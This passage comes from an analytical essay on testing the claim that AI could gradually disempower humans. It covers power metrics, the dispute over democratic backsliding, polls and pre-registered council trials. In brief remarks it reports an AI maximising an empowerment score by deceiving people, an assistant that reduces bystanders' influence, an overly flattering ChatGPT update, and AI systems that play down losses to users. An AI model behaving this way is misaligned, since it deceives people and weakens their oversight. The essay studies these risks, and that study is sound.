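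The comparison illustrates well why counting artworks can't measure influence, but it is a weaker model of how influence disappears. Indigenous peoples lost power largely through epidemics, war, the seizure of their land and schools that punished children for speaking their own languages, not by handing over decisions gradually for convenience. Kulveit and colleagues say only that these cultures are more vibrant "in some ways", and the many languages that have died out are a reason for that caution. The history also suggests why relative influence matters to people who are still comfortable. A group with little power over the state around it has little protection if the state later tries to take what it has.

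### Measures of power from AI research

Some AI researchers have tried to define influence precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. A widely used measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world. In a predictable environment, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can press one of eight buttons, each with a different effect, has 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons had the same effect, the person would have 0 bits, even if they liked the result.

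Empowerment doesn't depend on what people want, so it can rank a robot that blocks someone's goals above one that helps them reach those goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three turns to act. One robot lets them flip seven switches unrelated to the goals but blocks the goals themselves. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they choose. The person's empowerment is 9 bits with the first robot and about 3.7 bits with the second.

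They also show that outcomes can depend on people's wishes while usually going against them. In a case with two possible goals, a working interface delivers the one the person is pursuing 90% of the time, and a rewired version delivers the other one 90% of the time. An observer could learn the same amount about the person's goal from the outcome in both cases. But the rewired version, like the legislature that does the opposite of what voters ask, gives people what they want only 10% of the time.

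Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both problems by counting the goals a person could actually attain. Their measure of one person's power is

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Each C is the probability that the person would attain a particular goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who is certain to attain any of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person has zero bits. Extra options can also reduce power, because people make more mistakes when they have very many options to choose from.

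To combine different people's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

At ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each get a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but the combined score drops to about −0.1. A higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the fewest bits. At ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss.

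Heitzig and Potham want strong protection because disempowerment is their main worry, but someone else could reasonably choose a lower ξ. Someone has to choose a standard of evaluation before the formula can produce a number. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that an AI designed to raise this score might deceive people about one another's behaviour if the false beliefs helped those people attain their goals.

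The distribution of power matters because an AI can strengthen one person by weakening another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple grid worlds in which an AI assistant moved boxes to help a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursued its own goals. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over future states, then compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even with the same layout.

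Yang and colleagues designed these worlds to bring out the problem, and their simulated bystanders couldn't complain or adapt, so the percentages aren't a forecast for offices or cities. But the results show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being instructed to. Yang and colleagues' everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. At the scale of a country, according to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, it is much more likely that a small group of officials and owners will end up with extreme power than that everyone will lose power. In that case, a measure of what humans as a whole can do might stay high while most people's influence collapsed.

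Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a formula that a company could apply to records of how people use its AI. It requires the share of attempts in which people got what they were pursuing, p, and the share that would have succeeded by chance, q. The outcomes then carry at least this many bits of information about people's goals:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If people have four equally likely goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one of them, q is 25%. A success rate of 90% then gives at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If the rate falls to 40%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.08 bits. But to measure the success rate, the company would have to know what each person was trying to do, and people often work that out only as they go along.

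People's goals may also change because of the AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss by the goals they started with, and leaves changes in those goals to future work. This sensibly simplifies the mathematics, but it adopts the earlier values as the standard, which the sceptic disputes.

### The dispute over democratic backsliding

Political scientists have already tried to detect a gradual loss of popular control, and they disagree about whether it happened. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to rate features of each country's politics, such as whether its elections are free and fair. In 2023, V-Dem reported that the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1986 level.

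In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that require little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were undermining democracy, those leaders should be losing fewer elections, but they found little sign of such a drop.

| Indicator | Global trend |
| --- | --- |
| Governing party loses an election | No clear change since about 2000 |
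| Winners' share of votes or seats | Slightly lower in recent years |
| Leaders try to evade term limits | No clear trend (60 attempts in 234 cases, 2000–2018) |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng combined 12 indicators into an index whose 2020 value was almost the highest on record, whereas the average expert ratings had declined modestly. They suggest the experts may have become harsher, because the media now report more on threats to democracy or because people expect more of governments. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time. If the experts' standards have risen, a country that hasn't changed will seem to have declined.

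The choice of reference state may also have caused confusion. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that democracy stopped expanding and that some disappointed observers interpreted this as a decline because they were comparing the world with the one they had expected.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied that general gloom among experts should have lowered scores more evenly across countries. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11, with no significant change in more than 100. They argue that gloom should also have affected every kind of rating, but experts reported declines most often in freedom of expression, censorship and the treatment of civil society, and least often in the conduct of elections. V-Dem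 also lets experts revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic.

The lack of revisions is weak evidence, because an expert who has become stricter might apply the new standard to recent years without revising earlier ratings. The uneven pattern of decline is more persuasive. It also fits Knutsen and colleagues' main objection, that modern autocrats avoid the crude offences that are easy to count. For example, a leader who controls the news has less need to stuff ballot boxes.

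Knutsen and colleagues also argue that an indicator can be biased even if everyone would code it the same way. For example, everyone would agree that North Korea has "Democratic" in its official name, but that doesn't make it a democracy. Counting also involves more judgement than it seems to. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed 83% of the time on average. Little and Meng's index also gives term limits the same weight as the share of adults who can vote.

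In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng concede that leaders may be weakening democracy in ways that only expert judgement can detect, but they think those who claim this need to provide better evidence. They say all sides accept that backsliding is happening in at least some countries. The remaining disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what democracy is. Democracy was fairly stable worldwide if it consists of elections that governments can lose, but there is a stronger case that it declined if it also requires a free press and an active civil society.

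Researchers who measure influence under AI would face both problems. The legislature whose responsiveness fell from 30 points to 5 could still do well on Little and Meng's election indicators, because voters might vote out the governing party as often as before, with little effect on which policies the legislature adopted. Asking experts to rate how much influence people have would get closer to what matters, but experts who read alarming news about AI every day might start to give harsher ratings. V-Dem has taken a useful precaution since 2020 by asking newly recruited experts to rate selected dates going back to 1900, so that they don't judge recent years only against one another. Pauly proposed much the same remedy for fisheries scientists.

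### When people are better off with less influence

In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage. A Gallup poll the next year found that almost three quarters of Americans disapproved of such marriages. The majority had lost influence over the law, and few people now think that was bad. Someone who values influence could reply that the couples gained control over their own lives, but that ranks one kind of influence above another, which no measurement can do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves doubt that direct democracy would better satisfy citizens' preferences in the long run, partly because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes.

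People also give up influence to get what they want. Suppose a town's residents vote on every speed limit, and 20 people die on the roads each year. They then let an AI set the limits, and deaths fall to eight a year. The residents have less say over speed limits, so responsiveness has fallen. But they wanted safe roads, so they have gained power if power is measured by the goals people can attain. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this point to government in general, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so if AI systems reliably pursued people's interests, it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control.

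As with the AI judges, much depends on whether the residents could take the decision back from the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki think meaningful influence requires that people can shape an AI's objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangement, but not that they supervise everything it does. On that view, the town has lost little as long as it can still replace the AI. *Who's in Charge?* similarly distinguishes an individual's deference to AI from disempowerment. Someone who regards political control as a valuable capability might still consider it a loss that residents no longer settle such questions together. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but they admit that the scale isn't calibrated.

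In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much influence people should keep. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

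The disagreement is real, although some of it may be positioning, since the companies compete with one another. Better data wouldn't end it. If researchers showed that responsiveness had fallen from 30 points to 5, people who want humans to stay in charge would consider it an emergency, while people who believe humanity should hand over many of its decisions might welcome the fall, provided the decisions were better.

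Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. This distinction is hard to apply, though most people would probably accept some version of it. An AI that drives one car where its passenger asks is completing a task. If the same AI drove every car in a city and chose their routes, it would also decide which streets were quiet and which shops got passing customers, matters that residents used to settle by voting.

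## Whether the gradual-failure claim can be tested

A resident of the city where one AI drives every car might warn that people there are slowly losing control of their lives. A neighbour might answer that the roads are safe and nobody is complaining. Evidence can't settle their disagreement until the resident says what the warning predicts.

The gradual-failure claim says only that AI *could* cause a catastrophic loss through many small changes, and almost nothing can refute a claim about what could happen. Forty good years in one country would be compatible with it. It is more useful to claim that AI probably will do this unless people take particular steps, because that claim can turn out wrong. It has five parts:

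1. Human influence falls.
2. AI causes the fall.
3. The result is worse.
4. People do not notice in time.
5. The loss cannot be undone.

Different evidence would count against each part. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Part | What would count against it | How soon | Does it depend on a disputed standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence falls | Measures such as responsiveness hold steady where AI does much of the work | Five to ten years, because yearly figures are noisy | Slightly. Someone has to choose whose influence to measure. |
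| AI causes the fall | Influence falls just as fast in similar places that use little AI | A few years after some places adopt AI and others don't | No |
| The result is worse | People are no worse off by the standard that the person making the claim chose in advance | Quickly for hunger or early deaths. For influence itself, data alone can't show it. | Yes, except for harms that almost everyone condemns |
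| People don't notice in time | People identify a particular loss while they can still reverse it | Now, in any town or profession that relies heavily on AI | Partly. People can notice a change without agreeing that it is a loss. |
| The loss can't be undone | People take decisions back from AI at a cost they can bear | Now for a town, perhaps decades for a whole economy | Partly. People disagree about which costs are bearable. |

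The sceptic's argument about disputed standards is therefore a much bigger problem for the third part than for the others. People who welcome government by AI and people who dread it could run the same study of whether influence fell and whether AI caused it.

Evidence for one part of the claim also does little to establish the whole. Suppose each of the five parts has a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Proving the first part would raise that chance only to about 24%.

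A catastrophe wouldn't need all five parts, because people could see it coming and still fail to stop it. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks this is what will probably happen. If countries can't agree to pause the development of AI, they are even less likely to agree to stop using it, since any that held back would fall behind their competitors. Zvi also asks what people would do if measurements did reveal a problem. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't involve shifting baselines. A writer who accepts it should drop the claim that people won't notice and look for evidence about whether people can coordinate.

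### What silence can show

Calling a decline "unnoticed" can make the claim hard to disprove. If nobody in a city complains about a change, a resident who believes the city is declining can say that an unnoticed decline would produce no complaints. That is true, but a harmless change would produce none either, so the lack of complaints doesn't show which one has happened.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. People update their opinion by multiplying their starting odds by this ratio. Suppose there is a 90% chance of silence if the city is in unnoticed decline, and also a 90% chance if the change is harmless. The ratio is 1, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance of decline should still think it is 20% after observing silence.

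The resident might also treat complaints as confirmation, because they suggest people are finally seeing what they have lost. Then nothing could count against the claim, which is inconsistent with the rules of probability. If complaints are evidence of harm, their absence has to be some evidence against it, however weak. Suppose a harmful change leads to protests 30% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the estimated chance of harm starts at 20%, a protest should raise it to 43% and silence should lower it to 16%. Silence is much more common than protest, so the average estimate stays at 20%.

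Complaints also count against the fourth part of the claim. The Fields medallists protested quickly and publicly, so if AI is harming mathematics, the harm has not gone unnoticed.

To tell a hidden decline from a harmless change, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on people complaining unprompted. They could show residents how much say people had ten years ago and ask what they think of the difference. Suppose most residents would object in 70% of cities with a hidden decline, but in only 10% of cities where the change was harmless. The likelihood ratio is then 7, so if the chance of a hidden decline in a city was 20% beforehand, finding that most residents object would raise it to about 64%.

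Like old catch records, this method can show that residents are unaware of a change or underestimate it, but it can't show whether those who accept the change have judged it well.

Someone who claims that AI is bringing progress faces the same difficulty, because they can interpret silence as satisfaction and protest as nostalgia or status quo bias. People also overlook gradual improvements, so unnoticed progress is as easy to assert as unnoticed decline. Where both claims predict the same observations, neither is more testable. Either could still be true, but nobody should be very confident in a claim they can't check.

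### Whether people will resist or adapt

Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out resistance and negative feedback applies mainly to the fourth and fifth parts of the claim, and has some historical support. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička suggests that resistance to AI could be better organised than earlier revolts because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled.

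Some organised opposition already exists. In March 2026, left-wing, right-wing and religious groups jointly demanded human control over AI. According to Dawn, they wanted a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five US states.

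People who resist have noticed something, but they may still lose. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective, because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. This is plausible, but it makes a lack of protest harder to interpret, since people might be content or the state might have stopped them from organising. To tell which, researchers would need to look for direct signs of suppression, such as arrests and banned meetings.

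Jedlička's own forecast is hard to test too. On this account, disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest breaks out without warning. Ten years without unrest would therefore fit both this forecast and the scenarios Jedlička criticises.

Jedlička also points out that a prediction about AI can turn out false because it prompts people to act. A successful warning would then look like a false alarm. For example, engineers spent years preparing computers for the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, though those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

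Comparing countries could help test the claim for AI as well. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, and therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. If adoption does vary in this way, researchers will be able to compare the results. The effects of each country's approach will be hard to isolate, though, because countries trade with one another and may use the same AI systems.

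Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many steps lie between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to foresee every harm, so they want institutions to get better at responding to surprises, including slow and diffuse ones.

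Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. They also say it is as much a prescription as a prediction, so if institutions failed to adapt, the prediction might have been wrong, or people might have ignored the prescription.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could fail. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They made another commitment in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves very rapidly. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if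 people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Even if it does spread slowly, that may not be reassuring, because an institution that takes decades to adopt a useful technology could take just as long to respond to a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

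The joint statement also shows that near-term evidence may settle little. It came from a workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Neither camp was defending the gradual-failure claim, but near-term evidence could also fail to settle that claim. If AI does more of the work for ten years while people get richer, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that society is adapting, and Kulveit and colleagues can say that prosperity is hiding a loss of influence. Income figures won't distinguish between the two views, though measures of influence might.

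### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superhuman AI rather than the gradual-failure claim. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts nothing testable about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, though they don't demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new observation after the fact.

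The first complaint is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, which is largely a theory about the earlier stages. Kulveit and colleagues imply that institutions will serve people less well as they come to depend less on people's work. Researchers can already study this in countries that live on oil revenue, and can look for it in firms and agencies that replace staff with AI. If institutions that no longer needed people went on serving them just as well, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

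The second complaint applies better to the gradual-failure claim. Kulveit and colleagues expect most people to lose economic power if governments leave AI profits with the companies. They also expect that if governments tax the profits and pay everyone an income, the state will gain leverage over people who depend on it. Both predictions could be right, but someone who predicts disempowerment under either policy should say what result would show that redistribution had worked.

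Zvi raises the possibility that humanity has already passed the point of no return. This version of the claim is even harder to test, because nothing people could observe today would rule it out.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends the gradual-failure claim by comparing it to a chess game against a master, which a beginner can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will decide it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a detailed account of how the failure would happen. But people trust the chess prediction because masters have beaten beginners in many games, and no civilisation has handed its work to AI before.

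Barnett and colleagues trust repeated correction, in which companies release an AI system, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. They credit this process with making language models far more controllable. It works well for sudden faults. When an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, for example, users noticed within days. But if engineers compare each version only with the one before, they could miss slow changes that add up to a large shift, as Pauly's scientists did. Keeping an old version and testing new ones against it would help.

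*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people will understand a gradual risk much better once it starts to unfold, and can respond then. Yet it also sketches a scenario in which this doesn't happen. Anyone who wants to can see what is happening, but most people deny it or deny that it is bad. Customers come to prefer AI systems that play down the losses, and companies stop selling more truthful ones. Researchers can at least test this scenario early by studying which systems people choose and which ones companies withdraw.

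The commenters also argued about whether the powerful notice when they lose power. One defender of the claim pointed out that British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although monarchs once had a real say over the money. Another reader replied that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in the struggle over royal power. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real influence, but it is poor evidence that nobody would notice the loss of influence.

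### What opinion polls measure

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC, a US polling centre, found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. Experts have also warned about AI. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Görgen (2026) describes in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

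This is good evidence against the idea that people are drifting into an AI-run society without thinking about it. But being worried about AI is different from noticing a particular loss, which requires knowing roughly what has changed and by how much. Someone may be afraid of losing their job, or of human extinction, and have no idea that their council now follows an AI's advice on nearly every planning decision. An old fisherman who could name the species that had disappeared had this kind of specific knowledge, which he couldn't have got from a general feeling about the state of the sea.

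Researchers can test whether worry is evidence of local change by comparing towns where AI runs the planning office with towns where it doesn't. If 64% of people are worried in both groups, a resident's worry is no evidence of whether AI runs their town's planning office. If 80% are worried in the first group and 50% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a resident's worry is weak evidence that it does.

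"Too fast" also has no fixed meaning. Suppose 64% give the same answer in 2036, when AI is developing twice as fast. Opinion would look stable, but people would be judging the new pace by what they had got used to. Pollsters could reduce this problem by asking people to rate the same imaginary town every year, perhaps one where AI decides planning applications and residents can appeal to a human. If the ratings rise, people's standards must have changed.

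The most useful questions would be specific and have answers that researchers already know. For example, researchers could ask residents who made the last big decision in their town, whether residents could have changed it, and how such decisions were made five years ago. If most people answered correctly, and soon enough to do something about the change, that would count against the fourth part of the claim, at least in that town. If they knew that AI's role had grown but consistently underestimated by how much, that would be evidence of a shifting baseline.

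### Agreeing on a test in advance

A workable test would fix the measures, the standard and the thresholds before anyone saw the results. Suppose 40 town councils agree to take part. Researchers randomly assign half to start using AI now to draft and assess proposals, and the other half to wait five years. The main measure is responsiveness, the gap between how often a council adopts popular and unpopular proposals. Everyone agrees to count a fall of 10 points due to AI as a substantial loss of influence.

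| | Responsiveness at the start | After five years | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councils with AI | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Councils that waited | 30 | 26 | −4 |

Compared only with their own past, the councils with AI have passed the threshold. But the councils still waiting for AI lost 4 points without it, so the best estimate of AI's effect is 8 points. Like dynamic B0 in fisheries, the waiting councils provide an estimate of the present without the suspected cause. The estimate is imperfect because officials there may have used chatbots privately, in which case the comparison would understate AI's effect.

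Chance could also easily make the estimate wrong by about 6 points in either direction if each council decides on 200 proposals in each period, half of them popular. AI's true effect is then probably between 2 and 14 points. That would be some evidence that AI reduced residents' influence, but not enough to tell whether the reduction was as large as 10 points. Researchers should agree beforehand to call such a result inconclusive, or both sides will claim that it supports them.

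Nothing so far shows that the fall was bad. To judge whether it was, the organisers could recruit people with different values and ask each to write down in advance which results they would call a loss. One resident might care most about self-government and call any fall of 10 points a loss. Another might care about living standards and object only if services got worse. A third might want good decisions and worry mainly about whether the council could still replace a bad AI.

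All three might call it a loss if influence fell, services got worse and the council could no longer manage without the AI. If influence fell but services improved and the council could still take over from the AI, they would disagree, and the researchers would report the disagreement. The researchers could then not count relative disempowerment in a comfortable society as a decline unless people who cared little about influence for its own sake had agreed to count it as one.

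Rivals can sometimes agree on such things. The groups that Dawn described had little in common politically. In the Asterisk statement, both camps agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over government decision-making. But a test would need a more exact threshold. Like the bank with its loans, a council might formally make every decision while almost always following the AI's advice.

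Agreement in advance doesn't make people right. Both camps also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that prediction failed within a year, when AI began proving major open conjectures. It was still better than a prediction with no date, because everyone could see that it had failed.

A sceptic could object that thresholds written today favour today's values. If residents in 2035 think the old threshold was misguided, they can publish their own verdict beside the original one, as the World Bank did when it raised its poverty line. They may be right to reject the old threshold, but they will know that some of the apparent improvement comes from changing the standard.

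The test could also affect what it measures. If researchers publish the figures every year, residents will probably notice a decline they would otherwise have missed. That is good for the residents but makes it harder to find out whether they would notice on their own. Researchers could solve most of this problem by interviewing residents shortly before each set of results comes out.

The fifth part of the claim is the hardest to test safely. Each council could switch off its AI for a month and see whether staff could still do the work. Failure would give a council early warning, but success would show only that one town could recover while others still had experienced officials to lend. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points beyond which people could not regain their influence as an open research question. Nobody could safely find such a point by letting a whole civilisation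 cross it, so governments would have to decide how much to rely on small trials.
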